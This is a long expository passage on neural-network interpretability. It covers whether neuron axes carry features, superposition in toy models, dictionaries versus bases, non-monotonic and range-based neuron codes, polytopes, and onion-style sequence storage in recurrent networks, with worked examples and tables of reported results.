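A neuron that passes such a test can still respond to other things. When Gurnee and colleagues ran the compound-word neurons on a much larger body of text, they responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. The sum of three of these neurons' activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers observed. So in these early layers, features seem to lie along combinations of a few neurons. Another neuron looked like a detector for the titles of scientific papers, with a score above 0.95 out of 1, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest came from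 section headings, which were too rare in the test data to affect the score.

Some neurons in the middle layers look much closer to having a single meaning. One responds almost exclusively to French text, and setting it to zero in the smallest model raised the prediction error on French passages by an average of 8%, while barely affecting other text. In the largest model, the equivalent increase was 0.2%. Gurnee and colleagues cautioned that they could not prove such a neuron has only one meaning, because it might also respond to something very rare.

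### Comparing separately trained networks

If neuron axes carry the features a task requires, networks trained separately on that task might develop the same neurons in a different order. *Universal neurons in GPT2 language models* uses this idea to search for important features by looking for neurons that recur across models.

Brown and colleagues tested for a shared basis by pairing the neurons of two image classifiers, trained from different random starting weights and with the data in a different order, so that the average correlation between paired neurons was as high as possible. This correlation hardly changed when they made the networks up to 32 times wider, and in all but the narrowest networks it was lower than for two untrained networks. Earlier studies had suggested that wide networks nearly share a basis, because one can reorder the neurons of one network, average its weights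 with those of another, and get a network that still works. But Brown and colleagues found that averaging worked better in wider networks even without reordering, and even when they averaged a trained network with a random one. They concluded that averaging works in wide networks because those networks tolerate more noise.

*Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Its method can compare layers of different sizes because it lets a neuron divide its match among several partners. Khosla and Williams gradually rotated one network's activation vectors and measured how well its neurons still matched those of another network. The match was best in the original coordinates and got steadily worse as the rotation grew. This was true for networks with different starting weights, architectures and training images, in both early and late layers.

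The two studies used different standards of comparison. Khosla and Williams showed that neurons match better than randomly rotated axes would, while Brown and colleagues showed that they are far from matching one to one. In another experiment, Godfrey and colleagues connected the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another, with a small adjustable layer in between. When this layer could apply any linear map and shift, the combined network was almost as accurate as the originals. When it could only reorder and rescale neurons, accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points at all but one of the places they tried. Much, but not all, of the difference between two networks is therefore in the order and scale of their neurons.

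The source of the rest is less clear. Brown and colleagues found that copying the first two blocks of one network into another, and freezing them before training the second, made the two networks' later neurons much more alike. The early layers, which depend on random starting weights, seem to influence which axes the later layers use. So a network can depend on its neuron axes even though another training run would have produced different ones.

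### Forcing features onto neurons

One can design a network to encourage features to align with neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual nonlinear function in their language models with SoLU, which multiplies each neuron's input by a share between 0 and 1. The softmax function sets these shares, giving much larger shares to larger inputs, and they add up to 1.

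This shrinks features that are spread over many neurons. The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have length 4. SoLU turns the first into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), which is almost as long as before, and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1. Neurons became much easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models that were 30 to 50% smaller.

Adding LayerNorm after SoLU restored the performance. LayerNorm divides by the overall size of a vector, so it enlarges the vectors that SoLU has shrunk. The division that makes the softmax shares add up to 1 therefore no longer affects the model's output. SoLU still exaggerates differences between the activations within a vector, but a feature spread over many neurons can survive as a pattern of small activations, which LayerNorm then amplifies.

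In blinded tests, the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear explanation rose from 35% to 60%, though by less in the largest models. This shows that a design choice can move features towards the neuron axes with little or no loss of performance. But people judged the activations before LayerNorm, where the spread-out features are small and easy to miss. Elhage and colleagues suspected that SoLU had made some features easier to interpret by hiding others.

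A more drastic method forces most of a transformer's weights to be zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder for the model to spread a feature over many neurons. This also makes the axes of the residual stream special, because rotating them would replace the zeros with nonzero weights.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested whether the remaining weights have simple roles. They set one weight to zero at a time and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short programs, each meant to describe those places, for example "the current word is *import* or *from*".

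To test a description, they kept the weight only in the places in the text that the description picked out. This had to undo at least 75% of the damage from removing the weight completely, while keeping the weight only in the other places had to undo no more than 25%. They also rejected descriptions that covered more than half of the text. The strictest version of the test required a good average score on ten new samples of text, reliably above what an uninterpretable weight would get. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed.

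| Model | Text used to write the description | Strictest test on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Python code, about 99% of weights zero | 37.3 | 15.0 |
| Simple stories, about 98% of weights zero | 21.4 | 9.6 |
| Simple stories, dense | 13.2 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 0.4 |

The cleanest comparison is between the two story models, which have the same architecture. The sparse model's rate is about six times as high as the other's. The exact percentages are less reliable. Using a different language model to write the descriptions changed some rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same. The abstract also gives a higher range for sparse models, 12 to 31%, than the strictest test supports.

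Most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still failed. Some may have roles that these short programs cannot express, because the programs mostly check one word or its immediate neighbours. Each description also covers only when a weight matters, not what it computes. In the Python model, one neuron seems to detect numbers, but its nine incoming weights have separate descriptions, some for one-digit numbers and others for two- or three-digit numbers, so even a neuron with a clear label can combine several more specific conditions.

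### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers can use neurons to describe a computation without assuming that each neuron has a single meaning. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the language model Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are". They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on the model's preference for the correct verb form, then kept the top ones and replaced the rest with their average values. Keeping about 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each word position, preserved almost all of the preference. Replacing only those 200 removed almost all of it.

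This is about as few units as Arora and colleagues needed with features from sparse autoencoders, which researchers had introduced partly because neurons seemed too hard to interpret. When they instead used the coordinates of the output that the MLP adds to the residual stream, they needed about 100 times as many units. Neurons also reproduce the layer exactly, while a sparse autoencoder leaves an error that its features don't explain.

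A small circuit can still contain neurons with several meanings. A neuron that responds to both plural subjects and chemical formulas will seem to detect only plurals if it is tested on sentences without chemistry. The four sets of sentences in this test all follow fixed templates, so the test may have missed many of the neurons' other roles.

The neuron axes can therefore serve as a basis in the strict sense. They describe every activation vector exactly, and for some tasks they do so with few active neurons. They are less suitable as a list of features because, although some neurons come close to representing one feature each, many respond to several. Experiments with SoLU suggest that separating features into different neurons can reduce performance or make some of them harder to detect.

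## Representing more features than dimensions

If a layer with 512 neurons represents 600 features, each along its own direction, the features are in superposition and their directions can't form a basis. An example with three features in a plane shows how later layers can still read such features, and when they can't.

### Three directions in a plane

The directions w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87) have length one and are at 120 degrees to each other. A layer with two numbers can represent three features of strength f₁, f₂ and f₃ by the activation vector f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃. A later layer can estimate a feature's strength by taking the dot product of this vector with the feature's direction, which is the sum of the products of matching entries.

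Suppose only the first feature is active, with strength 1. The activation vector is (1, 0), and the three readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The first is correct, but the other two should be zero. These errors are called *interference*, and they occur because the directions overlap, so one active feature affects the readouts of the others. Both errors are negative, so ReLU replaces them with zero and leaves 1, 0, 0. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that this works for any one active feature at any positive strength.

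If the first two features are both active, the vector is (0.5, 0.87) and the readouts are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. After ReLU they are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which identifies the right features but halves their strength. If all three are active at strength 1, the directions cancel and the vector is (0, 0). An input with none of the features also gives (0, 0), so no later layer can distinguish the two inputs.

The coordinates are no longer unique either. The vector w₁ + w₂ equals −w₃, so the coefficients (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) describe the same point. So do (2, 2, 1) and infinitely many others, because adding the same number to all three coefficients changes nothing. Choosing among them requires an assumption about the features. If we prefer the fewest nonzero coefficients, the answer is (0, 0, −1). If we instead forbid negative coefficients, (0, 0, −1) is excluded, but (1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 1) are both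 still allowed. If we use the fewest nonzero coefficients with none negative, the answer is (1, 1, 0), and every other vector in the plane also gets exactly one set of coefficients.

The three directions therefore form a dictionary rather than a basis. The coefficients are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them. For example, if the true strengths were (2, 2, 1), the two rules would still give (1, 1, 0).

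### The toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, investigated whether training produces such arrangements. They generated lists of n feature values, each of which was zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A small network had to compress each list x into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then reconstruct it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

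The columns of W are the feature directions, so Wx is the same kind of weighted sum as in the plane. Multiplying Wx by Wᵀ takes its dot product with each direction, and b adds a constant to each readout. Training minimised the average of Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Because the researchers had made up the features, they could check which ones the network kept.

With five features and two dimensions, the network represented more features when they were rarer. When every feature was always present, it represented the two most important in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never represented more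 features than it had dimensions. With 20 features and five dimensions, that version represented only the five most important at every level of sparsity.

The loss for a single active feature explains the difference. If feature i has strength 1 and the rest are zero, its contribution is

Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over the other features. The first term is large if the network drops feature i, and the second is the cost of interference. Without the ReLU, any overlap between two directions adds to the second term. With it, a negative dot product costs nothing, as with the two readouts of −0.5. In a pentagon, neighbouring directions have a positive dot product of about 0.31. The trained networks removed part of this interference with a slightly negative b, and made the directions longer to compensate for the reduction in the true values.

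Elhage and colleagues also measured what fraction of a dimension each feature receives. They divided ‖Wᵢ‖² by the sum of the squared dot products between all the feature directions and the unit vector along Wᵢ. For each of the three directions in the plane, the fraction is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3, so the three features together use two dimensions. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the fractions clustered at a few values, including 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles, 3/4 for tetrahedra and 2/5 for pentagons. These shapes occupied perpendicular subspaces, so each feature interfered only with the others in its group.

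The exact shapes may not matter much for real networks. Elhage and colleagues thought the shapes were partly a peculiarity of the toy model, and Shi and colleagues describe a model with a different loss in which the features form one large group instead of many small ones. In both models, features share dimensions, given suitable statistics.

Hidden neurons add another constraint because their axes are special. When Elhage and colleagues applied a ReLU to a hidden layer of five neurons, the network gave five features a neuron each if they were present at least half the time. When ten features were each present at most 4% of the time, the network assigned each feature to a pair of neurons, and five neurons form exactly ten pairs. Compound-word features in language models also seem to lie along combinations of a few neurons.

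In another experiment, a network had to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. Computing an absolute value exactly takes two neurons, so 40 neurons are enough for only 20 features. When features were common, each neuron handled a single feature. As features became rarer, more neurons handled several, and the network computed approximate absolute values for more than 20 features. At intermediate levels of rarity, the most important features tended to have their own neurons, while less important ones shared.

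Networks can compute with features in superposition as well as store them, but computing requires a larger network. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that, for families of yes-or-no tasks, the results of d tasks fit into a number of dimensions proportional to the logarithm of d, while a network that can compute every task in the family needs at least roughly √d neurons.

### How rare the features have to be

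If two independent features are each present in 5% of inputs, both are present in only 0.25%. The sceptic in the 2022 exchange argued that this is too rare for each feature to need its own neuron. But the 0.25% figure understates the problem with sharing a neuron, because the second feature is present in one in 20 of the inputs where the first is present.

Suppose the three directions represent independent features, each on (1) in 5% of inputs and off (0) in the rest, and the error is the sum of the squared errors of the three readouts. Exactly two features are on in 0.71% of inputs, with an error of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and all three are on in 0.0125%, with an error of 3. The average error is therefore about 0.004. The alternative is to give two features perpendicular directions and always guess the average value, 0.05, for the third.

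| Arrangement in two dimensions | Error if each feature is on 5% of the time | Error if each is on 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Two features kept, third guessed | 0.0475 | 0.25 |
| Three directions, best linear readout | 0.0475 | 0.25 |
| Three directions, dot products and ReLU | 0.0039 | 0.5625 |

When each feature is active on 5% of inputs, superposition reduces the error by a factor of 12. At 50%, it more than doubles the error, and it breaks even at one input in three. The middle row shows that rarity alone isn't enough. For independent features with equal variance, Shi and colleagues show that the total error of a linear readout is at least the variance of one feature times the number of features beyond the number of dimensions. Dropping the extra features gives the same error, so a purely linear network gains nothing from superposition. The sceptic's argument holds for this small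 case if a nonlinear function removes the interference.

Sparsity gives less protection against interference as more features share the same dimensions. Suppose each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the others. When a feature in a group of three is active, at least one other feature in the group is also active about 10% of the time. In a group of 20, this rises to 62%. This is a good reason for a network to keep its groups small, as the toy models did.

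A high-dimensional space has room for exponentially many almost perpendicular directions, but telling which features are active from the sum of their directions is harder than fitting the directions in. If each of 10,000 features is active 5% of the time, about 500 are active at once. Elhage and colleagues estimated the limit using a theorem from compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse lists of numbers from a few measurements. If every feature has a fixed chance of being active, the number of features a layer can represent grows only in proportion to its number of dimensions, although the proportion is larger for rarer features. Exponential growth is possible only if the number of features active at the same time stays small.

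Real features are also unlikely to be independent. Elhage and colleagues found that networks tended to represent features that never occurred together in opposite directions, and features that always occurred together in perpendicular ones. One network had ten dimensions and two sets of ten features, and the features in each set always appeared together. Directions from different sets overlapped, but those within each set were almost perpendicular. On an input that activates only one set, that set's ten directions are a basis in the strict sense. Another input may need a different basis, so this helps describe what the network does on a narrow range of inputs, but not everything it does.

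### The imagined larger network

Superposition can also be described as a small network simulating a larger one that has a neuron for every feature. In the plane example, the larger network has three neurons, one each for f₁, f₂ and f₃. Their axes form a basis of a three-dimensional space, where (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) are different points. The small network projects this space onto a plane and loses everything along the direction (1, 1, 1), so the two points coincide. The features therefore form a strict basis of the larger space, which has more dimensions than the layer.

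Projecting many features into fewer dimensions loses little information if most of the features are usually zero. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) call the result a "noisy simulation" of a much larger and sparser network, so they expect a real layer to have more feature directions than neurons.

The toy model shows that training can produce this kind of compression, but not that a language model contains a compressed larger network. Its inputs were the activations of the imagined network, so the extra features were present from the start. Elhage and colleagues also used the larger network to define features, as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. This definition allows for features that people don't understand, but the group admitted that it is slightly circular. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models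 are fundamentally made of features or features are a convenient description after the fact.

If the picture is right, two networks could imitate the same larger network and still look different. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) analyses a common way to compare networks, which is to compute how similar each network's activation vectors are for every pair of inputs and then correlate the two sets of similarities. A score of 1 means that the two sets match. If two networks compress the same n features into m neurons through independent random projections, their expected score is close to m/(m + n). With 1,000 features and 100 neurons, it is about 0.09. Two networks that share only some of their features can score higher than this if they compress their features less.

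Rotation can't explain such low scores, because it doesn't change the similarities between activation vectors. Two networks that represented the same features with perpendicular directions of equal length would score 1 however those directions were rotated. Liu and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on pretrained image and language models, and found that the models were more alike in their dictionary coefficients than in their raw activations. Superposition predicts this result, but the evidence is indirect because nobody knows the models' true features.

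### Telling superposition from rotation

Shi and colleagues define superposition in terms of feature directions rather than neurons. A set of features is in superposition if each feature's direction overlaps with at least one other's and a single decoder can recover all of their values to a chosen accuracy. Perpendicular features that are rotated away from the neurons fail the first condition because they remain perpendicular to each other.

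Overlap alone doesn't rule out a basis. The directions (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87) are 60 degrees apart, so they meet the first condition. They are also independent, so they form a basis of the plane, and a suitable matrix recovers both features exactly. Shi and colleagues therefore separately measure the number of recoverable features per dimension, and a value above 1 rules out a basis of features.

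Elhage and colleagues drew the line at independence instead. They listed four properties of a representation, each stricter than the one before:

- It is *decomposable* if it consists of features whose meanings don't depend on the values of the other features.
- It is *linear* if each feature also has a direction, and the activation vector is the sum of these directions weighted by the feature values.
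- It is *free of superposition* if WᵀW, the table of dot products between feature directions, is invertible. This is true exactly when the directions are independent.
- It is *basis-aligned* if every feature direction lies along the axis of one neuron.

The three directions in the plane have the first two properties. They lack the third because multiplying their table of dot products by (1, 1, 1) gives zero. Two perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the neuron axes have the first three properties but not the fourth. Elhage and colleagues expected the first two properties to be widespread in neural networks and the last two to hold only sometimes. The search for a rotation proposed in 2022 needs the third property and was meant to produce the fourth.

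A neuron that responds to unrelated things shows only that the fourth property is missing, or that the researcher has the wrong features in mind. Besides superposition and a simple rotation, it could have several causes:

- Training may leave features on a shared neuron even when there is room to separate them. Shi and colleagues describe work in which random starting weights happened to favour the same neuron for several features, and noise or a penalty on activity then preserved the arrangement.
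- The computation may require a mixture. A network can multiply x by y using the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. The neurons that approximate the two squares respond to both x and y, although there are only two features in a two-dimensional space.
- The network may store values in a way that no single direction captures, for example by packing two features into one number.
- The neuron may track one quantity that the researcher doesn't recognise. To someone who has never heard of entropy, a neuron that tracks it would seem to respond to both heat and the mixing of gases.

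Bricken and colleagues found another cause of polysemantic neurons when they tried to train language models without superposition. In the extreme case, they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, but the neurons were still not cleanly interpretable. They explained this with an example of a network that has one on-off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, which never occur together and each predict a different next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts the word after A perfectly and otherwise guesses among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even without superposition.

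Polysemantic neurons have so many possible causes that they are weak evidence that a real network has more features than dimensions. Elhage and colleagues offered a somewhat better argument. Their theory predicts more polysemantic neurons where features are rarer, and InceptionV1 has more of these neurons in later layers, where the complex features are probably rarer. More direct evidence would be a set of features that outnumber the dimensions and that one decoder can recover. Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a layer of 512 neurons and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 entries, most of which they judged interpretable. This suggests superposition, but a sparse autoencoder can split one feature into several entries, so there may be fewer features than entries.

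### What a dictionary can replace

A layer in superposition still has bases, such as its neuron axes, but no basis contains all of its feature directions. A dictionary can serve in place of a basis if each activation vector is close to a weighted sum of a few dictionary entries. Whether the activations determine which dictionary is correct is a separate question.

Finding an activation vector's coefficients is also harder with a dictionary than with a basis, where multiplying the vector by one fixed matrix gives them. A dictionary requires working out which few entries are active, and nobody knows an efficient method that finds the sparsest combination in every case. Bricken and colleagues deliberately used a weak method, a sparse autoencoder, which estimates the coefficients with one matrix multiplication and a ReLU, much like an MLP layer. They worried that a stronger method might recover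 variables that the model itself cannot extract from its activations. Such variables would not be features of the network, even if they made a very good dictionary.

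## Neurons whose response does not rise steadily with a feature

In superposition, features have distinct but overlapping directions. Two features can also share a single axis. If one number rises for both dog heads and car fronts, a later layer can't use a high value alone to distinguish them. The sceptic in the 2022 exchange avoided this problem with an encoding in which the number does not rise steadily with each feature.

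### Two signed numbers in one

Let X be the strength of the dog-head feature and Y the strength of the car-front feature. Every input contains exactly one of them. The present feature's strength follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so it can be negative, and the absent feature's strength is 0. The network stores a single number Z, which is X + m if the dog head is present and Y − m if the car front is present, where m is large.

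With m = 10, the network stores X = 1.2 as Z = 11.2 and Y = −0.7 as Z = −10.7. A later layer can use the sign of Z to identify which feature is present, then recover its strength by subtracting 10 if Z is positive or adding 10 if Z is negative.

Z has a *non-monotonic response* to X, meaning it neither rises nor falls steadily as X grows. At X = −1, Z is 9. At X = 0, Y is present instead, so Z is near −10. At X = 1, Z is 11.

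Two ReLU units are enough to recover X:

X = −9 ReLU(Z) + 10 ReLU(Z − 1)

At Z = 11.2 this gives −100.8 + 102 = 1.2. For any Z above 1, the formula equals Z − 10. For any negative Z, both units are off and the result is 0, which is the correct value of X when Y is present. Two more units recover Y in the same way, using −Z in place of Z and reversing the sign of the result.

Decoding fails in three situations:

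- The strength is so negative that Z leaves its usual range. With m = 10, this happens when X is below −9, which has a probability of about one in 10¹⁹. With m = 2 and a decoder adjusted to match, it happens when X is below −1, or 16% of the time that X is present.
- Both features are present. If the network adds the two codes, Z is 11.2 − 10.7 = 0.5, and the decoder returns −4.5 and 0 instead of 1.2 and −0.7.
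- The number format is too coarse. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI, 11.2 becomes 11.1875, which does little harm. But with m = 1,000, the format rounds 1,001.2 to 1,000, and the decoder returns 0 for X.

Encoding is harder than decoding, because the network has to store the nearly identical inputs (X, Y) = (0.001, 0) and (0, 0.001) as 10.001 and −9.999. The output of a ReLU network changes continuously with its input, so separating the two takes very large weights unless an earlier layer has already computed which feature is present. The sceptic offered the scheme only as an illustration and did not expect a real network to learn it in this form.

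In an appendix to their study of toy models, Elhage and colleagues describe a scheme that works even when both numbers are present. It packs x and y, both between 0 and 1, into t = (⌊Kx⌋ + y)/K, where K is a whole number and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With K = 10, x = 0.37 and y = 0.62 become 0.362. The first digit gives x to one decimal place, and the remaining digits give y. A network cannot round exactly, but it can approximate each jump in ⌊Kx⌋ with a steep slope. Even with K = 3 and fairly gentle slopes, the scheme lost less information than keeping only one number or storing their average.

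They still thought large models were unlikely to use such schemes widely. Most of a network's computation is linear, so the network would have to unpack the numbers before using them, and matching packing and unpacking steps may be hard to learn by gradient descent. They also estimated that the scheme needs about 36 neurons to beat linear compression. The sceptic's decoder needs only four neurons because it relies on the two features never appearing together.

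### Opposite signs

If the strengths are never negative, the network doesn't need an offset and can store Z = X − Y. A dog head of strength 1.2 then gives 1.2, and a car front of strength 0.7 gives −0.7. ReLU(Z) recovers X, and ReLU(−Z) recovers Y. Z rises steadily with X and falls steadily with Y, so two features can share an axis without a non-monotonic response. The opposite pairs in the toy models are an example.

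Shi and colleagues calculate how well the ReLU readout performs when each feature is independently on (1) with probability p and off (0) otherwise. The readout is wrong only when both features are on, because Z is then 0 and both seem to be off. It explains a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 95% when p is 5%. The best linear readout explains only half, however rare the features are, because X and Y contribute equally to the variance of Z and a linear readout cannot separate their contributions.

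In this toy model, one number can also rise with both features, as the defender originally described. Tom McGrath solved the case of two features and one dimension exactly in a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues. When both features are important and often present, the best solution can give them nearly equal weights of about 0.71. The network then reconstructs each feature as half of their sum, so it cannot distinguish them. McGrath called this the "confused feature" regime. Both outcomes described in the 2022 exchange are therefore possible, and which one occurs depends partly on how often the features are present.

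Researchers who study individual neurons can allow for opposite signs by treating a neuron's positive and negative values as separate units. Arora and colleagues label the units in their Llama circuits this way; for example, one unit is neuron 4920 in layer 21 when its value is negative.

### One concept or two

The sceptic thought the offset encoding showed that a network can distinguish dog heads from car fronts, while the defender counted the encoding as one concept with no short description. The defender added that one number holding a lot of information is not a problem for a theory, as long as there is a way to measure how much it holds.

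As with the merged features discussed earlier, the answer depends on whether later circuits use X and Y separately or only Z as a whole, so we can't determine it from the encoding alone.

The example shows that knowing an axis is not enough to know its features. Suppose X and Y are each present half the time. The best linear readout of X from Z explains only about 0.5% of X's variance, because nearly all the variation in Z comes from the jump between 10 and −10. Projecting onto another direction doesn't help, because Z's contribution to any projection is only a multiple of Z.

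Standard methods could easily miss this. A linear classifier would distinguish the two kinds of image perfectly from the sign of Z, but would not show how the network stores the strengths. The images with the highest values of Z would all contain dog heads, so a researcher who looked only at those would never see a car. Interventions would also be hard to interpret, because adding 1 to Z strengthens whichever feature is present, while adding 20 turns a car front into a dog head.

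One can also write the encoding as Z = X + Y + 10s, where s is 1 if X is present and −1 if Y is. The network then builds Z as an ordinary weighted sum of X, Y and s, and only decoding Z is nonlinear. Elhage and colleagues similarly note that one can see nonlinear codes as linear ones with more exotic features. But all three variables lie along the same line, so a list of feature directions cannot separate them without a rule for interpreting different ranges of values.

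### Regions of activation space

The decoder for X divides the Z axis into three ranges. Below 0, both ReLU units are off and the output is 0. Between 0 and 1, only one is on and the output is −9Z. Above 1, both are on and the output is Z − 10.

In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) proposed describing whole networks in this way. In a space with many dimensions, the ranges become regions with flat sides, called polytopes. All the activation vectors in one polytope turn on the same later neurons, so the later layers apply the same linear map and add the same constant to all of them.

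They started from a problem with treating features as directions. If an activation vector's direction gives its meaning and its length gives only the strength, lengthening the vector shouldn't change what it means. But when they scaled up the activations in one layer of InceptionV1, the network changed its classification of an image from cougar to cheetah. Scaling also distorts the value in the offset encoding, where doubling Z from 11.2 to 22.4 raises the decoded X from 1.2 to 12.4 instead of doubling it to 2.4.

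Black and colleagues tested three predictions, including that small regions would have a single meaning even where directions had several. They grouped nearby activation vectors from InceptionV1 and GPT-2 small, and most groups had one recognisable meaning. This is weak evidence for polytopes, because nearby vectors would have similar features under a purely linear code too. The main directions they found with a standard factorisation method also had largely consistent meanings.

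They also predicted that more boundaries would separate images of different classes than images of the same class. To test this, they counted how many later neurons switched on or off between two activation vectors and divided by the distance between the vectors. This ratio was slightly higher for images of different classes. The difference grew in later layers and did not appear in an untrained network.

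The results only partly supported the last prediction, that scaling a vector would change its class where boundaries are dense. Boundaries were densest about halfway between the original vector and zero, but scaling vectors up often changed the class in places with few boundaries.

Black and colleagues were not sure that the approach's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and a list of polytopes doesn't divide a representation into features that one can understand separately. But the approach does make precise the idea that a direction may have a given meaning only within part of the space.

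### Ranges within a coordinate

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, looked for different meanings in different ranges of a single coordinate. Their "neurons" are coordinates of a transformer layer's output vector, so they are closer to the axes of the residual stream than to hidden neurons in an MLP. They recorded each coordinate's values on human-labelled classes of text, such as news about sport or business. Each class's values usually followed a bell curve. In the coordinates with the largest activations, the curves for different classes had different centres and often overlapped little. They overlapped more in other coordinates and in early layers.

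Haider and colleagues' method, NeuronLens, assigns to each class the range within 2.5 standard deviations of its mean. To remove a class, it sets a coordinate to zero only when the value falls in that range. They compared this with setting the same coordinates to zero on every input. They chose the 50% of coordinates with the largest activations in BERT and GPT-2, and the top 30% in Llama-3.2-3B. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

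| Model and texts | Target class, always zero | Target class, range only | Other classes, always zero | Other classes, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, news | −27.1 | −26.1 | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| GPT-2, news | −87.1 | −84.9 | −15.5 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopaedia articles | −81.0 | −78.2 | −15.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama, news | −93.4 | −93.5 | −66.0 | −48.4 |
| Llama, encyclopaedia articles | −99.2 | −98.6 | −91.2 | −66.3 |

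In GPT-2 and Llama, using ranges removed the target class about as well as always setting the coordinates to zero, and did less damage to the other classes. It also did less harm to Llama's general language ability. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 7.0 to 8.0 with the news ranges and to 12.8 when the coordinates were always set to zero. Ranges also reduced the side effects of removing features found by sparse autoencoders.

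Some of this advantage is to be expected, because the range method leaves many values unchanged on inputs from other classes and so should do less damage to them. Setting the same number of values to zero at random would be a useful comparison.

The ranges also overlap considerably. If two classes have bell curves of equal width whose centres are two standard deviations apart, about 69% of the values for one class fall within the range assigned to the other. This overlap may be why the other classes in Llama still lost 48 to 66 points. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) summarises findings of a less orderly arrangement, in which a neuron's categories overlap across its range of activation, although the highest activations tend to be less mixed.

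Even separate ranges would not imply a non-monotonic response. Suppose a coordinate equals 3 times a sport feature plus 1 times a business feature minus 2 times a politics feature, and each text has one topic with a strength near 1. Sport texts then have values near 3, business texts near 1 and politics texts near −2. Each topic has its own range, but the coordinate still rises or falls steadily with every feature. A linear readout that also uses other coordinates may be able to separate all three topics. Haider and colleagues' results show that ranges are useful for interventions, but these results are compatible with ordinary feature directions.

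### Items stored by magnitude

Recurrent networks provide stronger evidence. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a single vector, its state, after each item. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks called GRUs to read up to nine random symbols and then repeat them. With 30 possible symbols, a network would need 270 directions to give each symbol a separate direction for each position, but the smallest network's state had only 48 numbers.

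Csordás and colleagues proposed that the small networks give each symbol one direction and record its position in the length of the vector along that direction. They called this an "onion" representation because the network decodes it layer by layer. It can work even in two dimensions. For example, the symbols A, B and C can have unit vectors at 120 degrees to each other, and the sequence B, A, C can be stored as B's vector plus 0.1 times A's and 0.01 times C's. The state's dot products with the vectors for A, B and C are −0.405, 0.945 and −0.54, so the network outputs B, which has the largest. It then subtracts B's vector, which changes the dot products to 0.095, −0.055 and −0.04, so it outputs A. Subtracting 0.1 times A's vector leaves only C's.

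GRUs can naturally produce such scales with their *gates*, numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of each new input enters the state. In the small networks, the gates closed gradually as the sequence went on, so later symbols entered with smaller weights. In the largest network, each gate closed sharply at a particular position, which kept different positions in different coordinates.

Csordás and colleagues tested which code each network used by editing its state after it had read a sequence, then checking whether it repeated the edited sequence exactly. For one kind of edit, they assumed that each position has its own subspace, a separate set of axes after some rotation, and replaced the values on those axes with values from another sequence. Another kind did the same for pairs of neighbouring symbols. The onion edit subtracted the old symbol's vector and added the new one's, both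 scaled for the position. The table gives the percentage of edits that worked.

| Numbers in the state | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 512 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

In the 64-number network, holding the scaling constant instead of letting it decay with position reduced the success rate of the onion edit from 87% to 21%. Linear classifiers and small nonlinear networks also failed to decode the whole sequence at once from this network, but decoders that removed each symbol before reading the next one succeeded.

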